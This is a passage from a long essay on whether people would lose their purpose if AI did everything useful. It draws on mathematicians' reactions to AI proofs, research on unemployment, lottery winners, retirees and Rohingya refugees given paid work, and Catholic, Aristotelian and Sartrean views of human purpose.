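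The claim that understanding was always the product of mathematics oversimplifies what mathematicians wanted. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), a professor of 45 years' standing writes that over the past century mathematicians came to give proofs more prestige than understanding. Kontorovich said in July that theorems have no intrinsic value in the universe. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) records that when he saw the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in October, he wrote that a human who had proved it would have won an instant Fields Medal. Collas could reply that the profession rewarded the wrong thing, and he does say that its funding was confused long before AI. Even if it did, many mathematicians built their lives around what the profession rewarded, and losing that still hurts.

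Collas also has to explain why anyone else would need a mathematician to make the journey. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, one of the podcast's hosts, asked the panel to suppose that AI could solve problems, pose interesting questions and explain mathematics better than any person. A mathematician in that world could still enjoy understanding a proof, as Levin did. But she would be in the same position as the doctor in the imagined world, because her students could learn the proof from a machine and her colleagues would not be waiting for her results.

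Collas comes close to arguing that mathematicians still have a real purpose. He says that a shared understanding exists only where people keep rebuilding it. If so, mathematics resembles the religious tradition in Bostrom's example, which would not continue if robots performed all the rituals. However well machines can prove theorems, people who want humans to go on understanding mathematics need other humans to do the understanding. Mathematicians would have this purpose only as long as enough people care whether anyone understands.

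Tao takes a similar view without dismissing the grief. In his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, which Scientific American covered, he listed some of the reasons people do research. Solving a hard problem used to serve most of them at once, since whoever solved it also understood the subject better and brought other people together around it, so mathematicians never had to decide which aim mattered most. AI can now pursue one at the expense of the others, for example by proving a major result that nobody can explain. He called this "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In an open letter in September, twenty-five Fields medallists, including Duminil-Copin, called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

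In *Mathematicians need to act* (2026), Chu agrees that understanding is the primary goal but draws a much gloomier conclusion. She imagines an oracle that correctly answers any mathematical question, and predicts that people would understand less mathematics and talk to each other about it less. Some evidence from teaching supports her. The podcast's panellists described students who get perfect marks on homework and then fail their exams, although Kontorovich sees a second group who use AI to learn faster. Chu proposes that mathematicians stop collaborating with AI companies for the foreseeable future and decide collectively how to use the technology.

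Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more hopeful. He pictures a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them, and says that a mathematician let loose in it would be unbelievably excited and immediately get to work. Hampshire's nightmare is also a library that contains everything, but Hampshire's novelist wanted to write the books, not read them as Litt's mathematician does. Most mathematicians have done both, and because of AI, they now have to find out which mattered more to them.

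### The optimists and the comparison with chess

Understanding AI interviewed more than twenty people at the July congress in Philadelphia, from new graduate students to prominent professors, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic about their own work in the near future. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to supply new theories while AI filled in technical details, and predicted that "the joy we get from studying math will not change". Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, was paying $200 a month for an AI tool that searched the literature and filled gaps in his proofs, but he chose the ideas and methods himself.

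Jordan Ellenberg gave the classic version of this optimism in a 2014 book. He wrote that whenever computers learn to do something that used to count as research, mathematicians reclassify it as computation and move on to something else. That has worked for decades, but it will keep working only if there is always something else that people do better, which Tsimerman doubts. He pointed out that sceptics first said AI would never do mathematics at all, then said it would win contests but never do research.

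The interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes result, the October release and the Riemann proof, so they show how mathematicians felt about AI as a capable assistant and are weaker evidence of how people feel when it overtakes them. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that colleagues found AI less threatening as a search engine than as a prover of theorems, and that younger mathematicians were generally more anxious because they were less established.

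When Strogatz asked whether mathematics would still be fun, Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study recalled arriving at graduate school and meeting people who were much better at it than he was. He concluded that he would never be the best and was happy to spend his life on a beautiful subject anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who needs to be the best. It works less well against Zaremsky's complaint, because Venkatesh, who later won a Fields Medal for his work, still had plenty of problems left to solve despite his gifted classmates.

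Richard Borcherds, also a Fields medallist, admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, according to Mint. He compares mathematics to chess, which people still study and enjoy. The author of Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) liked nothing more than to stare at a blank sheet of paper and think, and he believes nobody would stay in the profession without finding the process satisfying. This gives some support to Borcherds's comparison, since people who love the process can carry on with it whatever AI can do.

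Other mathematicians doubt the comparison with chess. Chess players aren't allowed to consult a program during a game, but nobody can enforce such a rule on researchers who work alone for months, so a mathematician who announces a theorem might have had help that she doesn't mention. Mathematics could become like a chess tournament where any player might be secretly using a program. That would spoil the competition, though it wouldn't harm someone who does mathematics as a hobby. Borcherds is probably right that people will go on doing mathematics, but he has not shown that it could still be the centre of a working life.

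### From one profession to everyone

The signatories of the September letter thought that their difficulties pointed to "issues that all of humanity might face". There are reasons to be careful about this. The people who wrote for Proofs and Prompts chose to do so, many of them within days of a shock, and a mathematician who felt fine had less reason to write. The October release is two months old and the Riemann proof only two weeks old, so nobody yet knows whether mathematicians will resemble Lee Sedol, who retired more than three years after AlphaGo beat him, or Ke Jie, who played on.

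Mathematicians are also unusual in wanting to discover things. Most people have never tried to, and they feel useful because particular people rely on them. A father who cooks dinner for his children doesn't care whether anyone has made the dish before. Hampshire's despair about originality would mean little to him, although he might recognise Chu's sadness at losing years of work she had looked forward to.

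Pure mathematics also differs from fields such as medicine in who benefits from AI. Chu repeats an argument from her friend Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University, that it would be wrong for a doctor not to use an AI tool that let her diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately. In most pure mathematics, the people who chiefly wanted the theorems were other mathematicians. When a machine proves a theorem, the people who gain the answer are largely the same people who lose the search for it, and some of them would have preferred the search, whereas a sick person would rather have the cure. Mathematics therefore shows how it feels to lose a purpose, but it leaves out most of the benefits that would be weighed against that loss.

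Some mathematicians would accept a smaller role for humans if AI could prove major results. Before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a speaker at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum said that he really wanted to see a proof, even if it meant human mathematicians would "become priests to oracles" (Physics World, 2026). In October, Giovanni Mongardi of the University of Bologna used almost the same image to lament the change, describing colleagues reduced to interpreting a machine god for the laity.

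Mathematicians have had it easier in one respect than people would in a post-instrumental world, because they can still go and work on the world's other problems. On the day he received his medal, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, and he said he wanted to steer as many people as he could into AI safety. He had as much reason as anyone to mourn the end of mathematics as he knew it, but he evidently thought making AI safe was more pressing, which is one person's judgment against the parity claim. However, he could leave a field where he expected people to become unnecessary for one where he thought they were badly needed, and no such field would exist if machines did everything useful better than people.

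## People who live without work

Tsimerman had other work to go to when he decided that his field was closing. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes asked what people would do when there was hardly any work left. The Great Depression had just begun, and he asked readers who mostly feared having too little work that winter to think about 2030 instead.

### Keynes's forecast

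Keynes's forecast that people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off within a century needs less growth than it seems to, because each year's gain builds on all the earlier ones:

1.014¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 and 1.021¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8

Average income quadruples in a century if it grows by 1.4 per cent a year, and rises eightfold if it grows by 2.1 per cent. Keynes assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. Both occurred, but rich countries still became about as rich as he had predicted, according to Project Syndicate (2014). But people in those countries still work about 40 hours a week on average, and the figure has not fallen since the early 1980s. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks widespread leisure will come late even with AI.

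Almost a century before ChatGPT, Keynes argued that evolution had shaped people to struggle for subsistence, and that if they won the struggle, mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". Humanity's permanent problem would then be how to use its freedom from economic cares to live "wisely and agreeably and well". He offered his well-known prediction of a fifteen-hour week more as a comfort than as an economic necessity. He thought the "old Adam" in people would make them want some work to be content, so they would share out whatever was left in three-hour shifts, but this would only "put off the problem for a great while".

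Keynes feared something like a general nervous breakdown. His evidence was the wives of prosperous men of his day, who no longer had to cook and mend but could find nothing more amusing to do, and rich people without duties or ties, most of whom he thought had failed disastrously at leisure. He was more hopeful about later generations. He suspected that purpose was partly a vice. A "purposive" man, he wrote, does not love his cat but his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, so he never enjoys anything now. Keynes thought people who no longer had to live like this could learn to take pleasure in things directly.

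Nobody has lived in the world Keynes described, but many people already live without work. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review research on several such groups, including unemployed people, lottery winners and retired people. The four researchers work at Google DeepMind, which is building AI. They conclude that people can live well without a job, and that how well they live depends mostly on whether they chose to stop working, what else they have to do, and what others expect of them.

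### Losing a job

The classic study of unemployment comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its textile factory at the start of the Depression. When Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied it for their 1933 book, about three quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work. The villagers had more free time but did less with it. Library borrowing fell by about half, even though it had become free. Men walked slowly along the main street, stopped often, and had trouble saying afterwards how they had spent the day. Women, who still had homes to run, walked faster. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who said that going back to the factory would be the happiest day of her life, and that this was "not only for the money".

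Poverty also caused some of the despair. The families lived on relief payments worth a fraction of their old wages, and the poorest were the most likely to have given up. A study of one poor village can't show how much of the despair came from idleness and how much from hunger.

Later researchers have got closer to an answer by studying factory closures. When a whole plant shuts, a worker's drinking or depression can't be the reason he lost his job, so any later decline is more likely to be an effect of the job loss. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment lowers mental health and life satisfaction by more than the lost income explains, and that the harm grows the longer a person is unemployed. In Denmark, workers who lost their jobs in closures had a death rate 79 per cent higher that year, and it was still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state,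 so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

More surprisingly, some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs, because many workers spend much of the day on something they don't enjoy. An unemployed man may have days as pleasant as his employed neighbour's and still think his life is going badly. This combination is more worrying for a solved world, because pleasant days would be easy to provide there, but people might still be dissatisfied with their lives.

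Jahoda later proposed that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, status, regular activity and a share in some collective purpose. Another psychologist, David Fryer, replied that the harm of unemployment comes from poverty, which stops people from planning their lives. A study of unemployed Australians gave some support to both views. Financial strain predicted wellbeing best, but status, structure and collective purpose also predicted it, while social contact and regular activity didn't. Wealth that reached everyone would deal with the poverty Fryer described. Of the other factors, only collective purpose is clearly about being useful, and a club or a choir could provide a good deal of structure and status.

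### Money without an empty day

Lottery winners offer a test of Keynes's gloomy view of the rich. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared players who had the same chance of each prize but won different amounts, so luck alone determined who won more. The survey invitation didn't mention lotteries, in case winners felt they ought to sound happy.

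Each $100,000 of unearned wealth, after tax, raised satisfaction with life by 0.037 standard deviations. In a line of a hundred people ordered by satisfaction, that would move someone in the middle past one or two others. The effect had not faded more than a decade later. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still and may have been zero, but the money did not appear to harm either.

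Keynes could reply that most lottery winners never faced the problem he described, because they kept their jobs. In the Swedish and American studies that Chan and colleagues review, between 85 and 89 per cent of winners went on working, even though the average prize in one American study was worth $7.2 million. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. Over a lifetime, winners spend only about 11 per cent of their unearned income on more time off. If whole countries do the same as they get richer, it is less surprising that they reached the income Keynes predicted without reaching the fifteen-hour week.

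Smaller, regular payments have a similar effect. In 2024 OpenResearch, a non-profit group with funding from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published results from a trial that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one or two hours a week less on average and spent most of that time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the gains had disappeared by the second. The payments were too small and too temporary for most people to give up work, so the trial is better evidence about the effects of a little extra security than about life without a job.

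### Retired people and the difference that choice makes

Most retired people are content. In large American surveys, more than 90 per cent say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that about 70 per cent felt much the same afterwards, about 25 per cent felt worse for a time and then recovered, and about 5 per cent felt better, often because they had hated their jobs. It found no group that felt permanently worse, but it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, which probably left out some who fared badly.

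Between 20 and 30 per cent of retired people say they had no choice about retiring, usually because they fell ill, lost their job or had to care for somebody. They report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health. Mothers show the same pattern. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, worse even than those who had a job but wanted to be at home. Chan and colleagues conclude that choice often matters more than whether a person works.

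This is good advice for any government that expects AI to replace many workers, but it is less reassuring about a solved world. People there might not be needed by anyone, even though they could choose how to spend their days. The doctor whose patients no longer need her is more like a surgeon whose hospital has closed than one who retires to go sailing, though she would have plenty of money, unlike most people who lose their jobs.

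Some of the apparent effect of idleness comes from shame. In a German study, people who had been unemployed for some time became markedly more satisfied when they reached retirement age and could call themselves retired, even though their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed the age at which their country allows early retirement. After that age, nobody expected them to have a job or thought they were failing in a duty to contribute, though they were no more useful than before.

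If shame causes much of the harm of unemployment, people without jobs might suffer less in a world where nobody works. British research supports this, finding that unemployment hurts people less when their partner is also out of work, or when many others of the same sex in their region are. But almost everyone in Marienthal was unemployed at the same time, and they despaired anyway. This doesn't refute the theory, because the villagers were poor and the rest of Austria still expected men to earn a living, but it does suggest that sharing unemployment with others is not enough to prevent despair.

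Retirement also has drawbacks that satisfaction scores don't measure. Early retirement appears to cause memory and other mental abilities to decline. On average, retired people also report slightly less purpose, although people leaving physically hard jobs with little freedom often report more. Retirees who volunteer tend to be healthier and have a stronger sense of purpose, and an hour or two a week seems to be enough, especially if they feel appreciated. Healthier people are also more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may not explain all of the difference.

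### Paid work in a refugee camp

All these comparisons share two problems. People without jobs differ in other ways from people with them, and the effects of work are hard to separate from the effects of being paid. Hussam and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid both problems and ran it in the camps in Bangladesh where some 780,000 Rohingya had taken refuge from massacres in Myanmar in 2017. Bangladesh does not allow the refugees to take formal jobs. Only 11 per cent of the people in the study had done any work in the previous month, and a typical man spent two and a half hours a day sitting idle.

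The researchers recruited 745 adults, about a third of them women, and used a random draw to put each neighbourhood into one of three groups for eight weeks:

- *Work.* 415 people had a part-time job for an average of three days a week, at 150 taka a day. This came to about 450 taka ($5.30) a week.
- *Cash.* 165 people received the same 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey.
- *Comparison.* 165 people received 50 taka a week for answering the survey.

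The job was to go round the neighbourhood four times a day and record what fifteen people were doing, such as cooking, praying or napping. The forms used drawings, so workers did not have to read. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to improve their services. They estimated that the pay at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week.

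To measure wellbeing, they combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, sociability, self-worth, sense of control and sense of stability into one index. The job raised it by 0.21 units compared with the third group. The same money without the job raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Symptoms of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, close to the 0.26 gap at the start between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence and those who hadn't. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Cash alone did improve one part of the index, life satisfaction, as the lottery prizes did in Sweden.

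After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers another week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About two thirds were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these volunteers 200 taka, about the average refugee's savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most turned it down and worked unpaid.

Hope that the job would lead to another does not seem to explain the results, because the researchers gave half the participants a certificate to show future employers and it made no difference to how the workers felt. A wish to please the people who had hired them is harder to rule out, but it would not make workers better at remembering strings of digits, and few people would give up 200 taka out of politeness. Workers also felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day, which suggests that they benefited from doing the job and not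 just from being able to say they had one.

### Being useful or being the breadwinner

The experiment provides less evidence about why the job helped. Not much on Jahoda's list seems to have mattered here. Workers talked to hardly any more people than those who got cash. A calendar showing their working days in advance did not help them. People who had been most idle before did not benefit more from the job than others.

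The best clue came when the researchers asked people to rank their own value to their family on a scale where the person who brought the most value counted as a ten. Men ranked themselves higher if they had the job and, if anything, lower if they had only the cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

This is strange if the men simply wanted to be useful at home. A father with the job and a neighbour with the cash each brought home 450 taka, and their families could buy the same food with it, but only the father who had earned the money thought he had become more valuable. He may have cared less about what his family gained than about being the breadwinner, a role he had learned to expect of himself. Customs about who earns can change, which gives some hope that people could adapt to a post-instrumental world. But the result also suggests that sharing out the wealth may not be enough,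 because everyone would then be in the cash group.

In *The Household at Work*, Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2024) returned to the camps to study 2,513 married couples and added a group that did similar work without pay. One spouse from each couple took part for six weeks. Paid work raised wellbeing by 0.11 standard deviations for men and 0.08 for women. Cash alone and unpaid work alone had effects between 0.01 and about 0.04, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

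The researchers suggest that people need to do something productive and also be paid for it. The data fit this, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that money and activity may each help a little and a paid job provides both. The researchers tested for this and could not rule it out. For women, even the difference between the job and the cash may have been chance, according to *Impact of employment on wellbeing*, a summary published by the International Growth Centre.

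The unpaid group also makes it harder to interpret the earlier finding that most workers would continue without pay. Those workers had already been paid for two months and may have come to see the task as their job, while people who were never paid may have seen it as a chore. Suits's carpenter is also unpaid, and he is happy, but he chose carpentry because he loves it, whereas nobody in the camps had chosen the task of counting napping neighbours.

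The couples provide more evidence that roles matter. Wives' wellbeing rose about as much when their husbands had the job as when they had it themselves, but husbands' wellbeing did not rise when their wives had it. *Household Preferences for Women's Employment* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, reports that both men and women would rather the husband worked than the wife.

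If paid jobs do people so much good, governments could provide them. Before the oil price fell in 2014, the Gulf states gave many of their citizens secure, well-paid public jobs with light duties, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees. During the Depression, the United States paid young men in the Civilian Conservation Corps to plant trees and build parks, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that this lengthened their lives by about a year. The Gulf jobs also made people dependent on the state. Gulf governments later cut subsidies and often responded with repression when the public objected. Kokotajlo had this sort of danger in mind when he said that rulers treat people better while they need those people's work.

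The refugees believed that aid organisations could use their forms, and the young Americans could see the trees. In a solved world, a worker in such a job who knew that a machine had already collected better data would have to pretend that his forms mattered. If the government hid the machine's work from him, he would be like the teacher who takes a pill to feel needed.

### What workers say they would do

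In one recent American poll, 67 per cent agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. But most people say they would leave their job if they could afford to. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports on a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, which ran in June and July with support from Google DeepMind. It asked workers what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit. A slight majority would quit for 80 per cent, and about three quarters would for their full salary. One in five would not quit even for 120 per cent, the highest offer.

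This seems to contradict the lottery studies, where nearly everyone kept working. Part of the difference is probably that people don't always do what they say they would. But the offers also differ, because a lottery winner can keep both the prize and the job, whereas workers in the survey had to quit to get the income. Many people may like their work enough to do it when they lose no income by it, but not enough to give up a whole salary for it.

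Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. A third cared most about the work itself, meaning its purpose, the chance to learn, or its contribution to society. Another 26 per cent cared most about pay and benefits, 23 per cent about the people they worked with, and 17 per cent about status. These shares hardly varied with income. The work itself came first for 32 per cent of workers in the lowest third of households by income and 34 per cent in the highest third. The differences between countries were larger. Pay came first for 38 per cent of the American workers but only 19 per cent of the Danes, whose welfare state gives them less reason to worry about it.

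Respondents then said what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income instead. Of those who had cared most about pay, 79 per cent chose leisure or travel, while 57 per cent of those who had cared most about the work itself chose volunteering or looking after others. Over half of the status-seekers said they would start a business or find another job. Judging by these answers, the people who would miss work most also have the clearest idea of what to do instead.

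Most of their ideas depend on other people's needs, since volunteers need someone to help and businesses need customers. The survey also treats the chance to learn and to contribute to society as one motive, although machines threaten the second much more. The one-third of respondents who value the work itself must therefore include some people who would be happy as amateurs and others who would feel lost without a way to contribute, and the survey doesn't show how many are in each group.

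Earlier research gave some reason to think that machines would take the worst jobs first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that jobs that are easier to automate tend to be less satisfying, partly because they are more repetitive. But those studies used estimates from 2013. In Jacobs's survey, 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers.

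### A society that still needs workers

Everyone in these studies belonged to a society that honours work and depends on it. Chan and colleagues call this perhaps the most serious limitation of the evidence, and it could bias the results in either direction. Unemployed people might suffer less if nobody looked down on them. Retired people might be less content if they had no career to look back on and had not earned their rest. The evidence is a better guide to the next few decades, when some people may lose their jobs to AI while their neighbours keep theirs. People would still be expected to work, so those without jobs would probably suffer much as unemployed people do now.

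Most of these people were still useful to somebody. Retired people look after grandchildren, and the women of Marienthal ran their homes on almost no money. The third premise of the purpose argument is about losing this usefulness as well as work, and nobody has lost it in the way people would in a post-instrumental world. The closest cases may be people too ill or disabled to do much for anyone, but their unhappiness could come from the illness or disability itself.

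The surveys of lottery players barely measured purpose. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, most of the questions were about happiness, anxiety, sleep and satisfaction with things such as money, friends and housing. Only a small part of the mental health index came close to purpose, by asking whether people felt important. The finding that retired people have slightly less purpose came from longer questionnaires on the subject.

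Even a perfect questionnaire could record only whether people feel that their lives have a purpose. If hedonism is right, only feelings matter, and the contented majority of retired people are strong evidence that life without work can go well. If Bostrom is right that purpose also depends on a person's real situation, someone could lose it without noticing and still give themselves ten out of ten, as the teacher who took the pill would.

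## Whether humanity is for anything: the Catholic answer and the secular denial

The teacher who took the pill lost his purpose only if his purpose was to be useful. The Catholic Church teaches that people have a higher purpose, which God gave them and no machine can take over. Many secular philosophers agree that humanity's purpose isn't to be useful, but only because they think humanity has no purpose. On either view, a superintelligence couldn't deprive humanity of a cosmic purpose.

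### The Catholic answer

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on human and artificial intelligence that Pope Francis approved, holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills, achievements or success. People have worth because God created them in his image, and they keep it even when they are unconscious or too old and ill to do anything for anyone. In its account, humanity's ultimate goal is happiness and full communion with God, and a person comes closer to perfection by loving more deeply rather than by knowing more.

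Machines can't take this purpose away, because it doesn't consist in producing a result. A machine can leave a mathematician with no theorems left to prove. But if it wrote a more beautiful prayer than the mother in the imagined household could, it would not have prayed in her place, and she would have as much reason to pray as before. Catholics have also always believed in minds greater than their own. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whom the Vatican cites repeatedly, held that angels grasp at once what people work out step by step, and he didn't think this left people without a purpose.

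The Catholic heaven is itself a post-instrumental world. Nobody there falls ill or goes hungry, and God doesn't need help with anything, yet Christians have never supposed that the people there lack a purpose. The note quotes Dante, who imagined the highest heaven as an intellectual light full of love and joy. So a Catholic can't easily maintain that people have a purpose only if they are needed.

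Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of letter a pope can write. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) sets out to safeguard the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers, as Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) points out. On 30 October he told a meeting of AI researchers at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons". According to the newsletter Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, he quoted his encyclical's claim that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain and don't know "from within" what love or work means. Before anything else, he asked what purpose the technology should serve, whereas most writers on a successful transition ask what purpose people will have. Leo thinks the Church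 already knows the answer to that second question.

Church leaders take a risk when they appeal to what machines cannot do. The Vatican wrote in January 2025 that AI could perform tasks but not think, and that claim would be hard to defend to a mathematician if an AI had just solved the problem she had spent her life on. But the Catholic answer doesn't depend on that claim. If an AI turned out to think and feel, Catholics would have to reconsider what the machine was, but they would have no reason to change their minds about what people are for.

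### Why the Church still worries about work

The popes' concern about jobs may seem odd if people don't have to be useful. Leo spoke against unemployment at his general audience on 4 November and said that economic development must continue to serve people and remain under their control, according to Aleteia's *¿Qué es el desarrollo económico?* (2026). A few days later in Argentina, he argued that one measure of an economy should be whether people can find work, according to Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity at Risk* (2026).

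The explanation is that people need more than dignity. A hungry man has as much dignity as a well-fed one, but he still needs food. The Vatican, quoting Francis, calls work "part of the meaning of life on this earth". It says that through work people grow, form relationships, exchange gifts and come to share responsibility for the world. This resembles Marx's woman who makes a coat for her neighbour, though Marx's account doesn't involve God. The Vatican concludes that replacing human work more and more would harm humanity and should not be the goal of technology. It therefore rejects aiming for a post-instrumental world at all, and not only the injustices that might occur on the way there.

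In Uruguay on 6 November, Leo quoted John Paul II's principle that work is for man, not man for work. John Paul argued in 1981 that the value of work comes first from the person who does it, and only then from what it produces. If so, a machine that makes better chairs doesn't make a carpenter's work worthless. The principle also gives no reason to preserve drudgery, which does little for the person doing it. But it doesn't explain how work that nobody needs could still give people a share of responsibility for the world.

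Leo also worries about how people will treat those who are no longer useful. El Observador's *Qué dijo el papa León XIV sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes his complaint that we credit computers with intelligence but struggle to recognise the dignity of people, whom we judge by their efficiency and cast aside when they stop being productive. Kokotajlo had a similar fear about rulers who no longer need anyone's labour. Believing that everyone has equal worth doesn't remove this danger, because the people in charge may not share that belief.

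Another danger is that people will stop wanting what only other people can give. The Vatican quotes the novelist Georges Bernanos, who thought the number of machines mattered less than the growing number of people who learn in childhood to want only what machines provide. Bostrom also wondered whether the preference for human company would die out, and was unsure whether anyone should regret it. The Church has no doubt that its loss would be regrettable, because it believes God made people for communion with one another as well as with him.

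Some of the Vatican's advice would protect people's purposes but could also do harm. It says that a human being must always make the decisions about a patient's treatment, so the doctor in the imagined world would still have an important job. If she only comforted her patients and answered for what happened to them, they would lose nothing, and the Vatican is right that sick people are often lonely. But if she could overrule a machine that was better at choosing drugs, some of them would die as a result.

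### Whether the answer helps people without the faith

As part of its answer, the Vatican bases human rights on dignity and describes these rights as something people of different beliefs can agree on. Immanuel Kant defended a similar idea on secular grounds in the eighteenth century, arguing that persons, unlike things with a price, have a dignity that nothing can replace. Anyone who accepts this has a good argument that people should get a fair share of what the machines produce, whether or not they contributed.

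But dignity isn't a purpose. The doctor's dignity determines how other people should treat her, but it doesn't help her decide what to do with her morning. An unconscious patient has as much dignity as anyone, yet that doesn't give her something worthwhile to do.

Love looks more promising, because a nonbeliever can also think that caring for others matters more than being clever. But the Vatican describes this love largely as care for people who are vulnerable or in need, and a solved world would have few of them. Benedict XVI, Francis's predecessor, addressed a similar problem in *Deus Caritas Est* (2005), arguing that even the most just society would contain suffering and loneliness, so no state could make love unnecessary. Bostrom imagines technology that could end most of the suffering. Loneliness is a better example of a need that would remain, at least for someone who wants a visit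 from another person and would not be satisfied with a machine.

That leaves communion with God, which helps only if God exists. An atheist can't adopt it just because it would solve his problem. If he could make himself believe in order to stop feeling useless, he would be like the teacher with the pill. Believers don't have this difficulty, since they think the purpose is real, but they may still grieve for the work they lose, as a devout surgeon can miss operating even when she is certain that God loves her.

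The Catholic answer also gives little support to the parity claim. The Church regards the question of purpose as profound but already answered. On 30 October, Leo said the most urgent challenge in AI was the need for international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*.

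### Aristotle's function argument

Catholic teaching on human nature owes a great deal to Aristotle, who thought humans had a characteristic function even though he didn't believe a god had designed them for it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that a flute player has a function and a good flute player performs it well, and that eyes and hands have functions too. He thinks it would be strange if carpenters and tanners had a function in their trades but none as human beings.

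To find the human function, Aristotle looks for something that only humans do. He rules out taking in food and growing, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. That leaves a life of activity guided by reason. He concludes that a good human life is one that uses reason well over a whole lifetime.

AI seems to cause trouble for the step where Aristotle rules out whatever other creatures do. If machines reason too, perhaps reason must be ruled out along with growth and perception, and no distinctively human function remains. An essay in the magazine Compact similarly argues that AI has already changed humanity's place in the cosmos, perhaps more than anything since agriculture, because people are no longer the only users of language. People have become less distinctive, but they haven't obviously lost their purpose, just as an only child's life has no less point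 once she has a sister.

Aristotle didn't require humans to be the only beings that reason, or the best at it. Later in the same work, he says that the gods spend their time in contemplation and that humans are happiest when they do the same. He finds it absurd to picture the gods signing contracts, paying back deposits or being brave, since they have no need to. People in a solved world would be in a similar position. They would have few chances to show courage or generosity, which require danger and want, but they could understand the world as well as their minds allowed. Aristotle also imagined automation, writing in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves.

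So the human function, in Aristotle's sense, has little to do with being useful. He ranked contemplation highest partly because people seek it only for its own sake. This ranking would support Collas's view that understanding was always the point of mathematics, but Aristotle would have to rank the nurse's virtues lower.

The argument has a more general problem. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that humans are also distinctive in making fire, having sex in every season and killing things for fun. No one thinks a good human life consists in doing these things as much as possible. Aristotle has to choose reason from the list because it is valuable, so his argument depends on reason's value rather than on its being distinctively human.

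### Sartre's reply

Jean-Paul Sartre rejected the idea of a human function in a 1945 lecture in Paris. He began with a paper knife, whose purpose comes before its existence because the craftsman knows what it is for before making it. People who believe in a creator, he argued, think of God as a superior craftsman who made humanity with a purpose in mind. Sartre thought there was no God and so no plan. He believed that a person first exists, and then makes herself into something by what she chooses.

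This is a better reply to the Church than to Aristotle, who thought an eye was for seeing but didn't think anybody had made it for that purpose. But Sartre would say that even a complete list of what humans characteristically do leaves each person to decide for herself what to do. He and Williams agree on this point.

Sartre told his audience about a student who had come to him for advice during the war. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to join the Free French in England. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her only comfort. If he went, he might help free his country or get stuck in an office, whereas if he stayed, he would certainly help one person. Sartre told him he was free and had to choose.

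The story illustrates freedom well, but each course attracted the student because somebody needed him. Sartre can say that a purpose doesn't have to come from God, but he can't show that there will always be purposes worth choosing. Someone who accepts the purpose claim worries that there won't be.

### Nagel and the purposes nobody would want

Other philosophers have asked whether a cosmic purpose would be worth having. Kurt Baier argued in a 1957 lecture that asking a servant at a garden party what he was *for* would insult him by treating him as a gadget. He thought Christianity insulted humanity in the same way. Catholics can answer with a teaching of the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's bishops in the 1960s, that humans are the only creatures on earth God wanted for their own sake. On this view, God isn't using people like gadgets.

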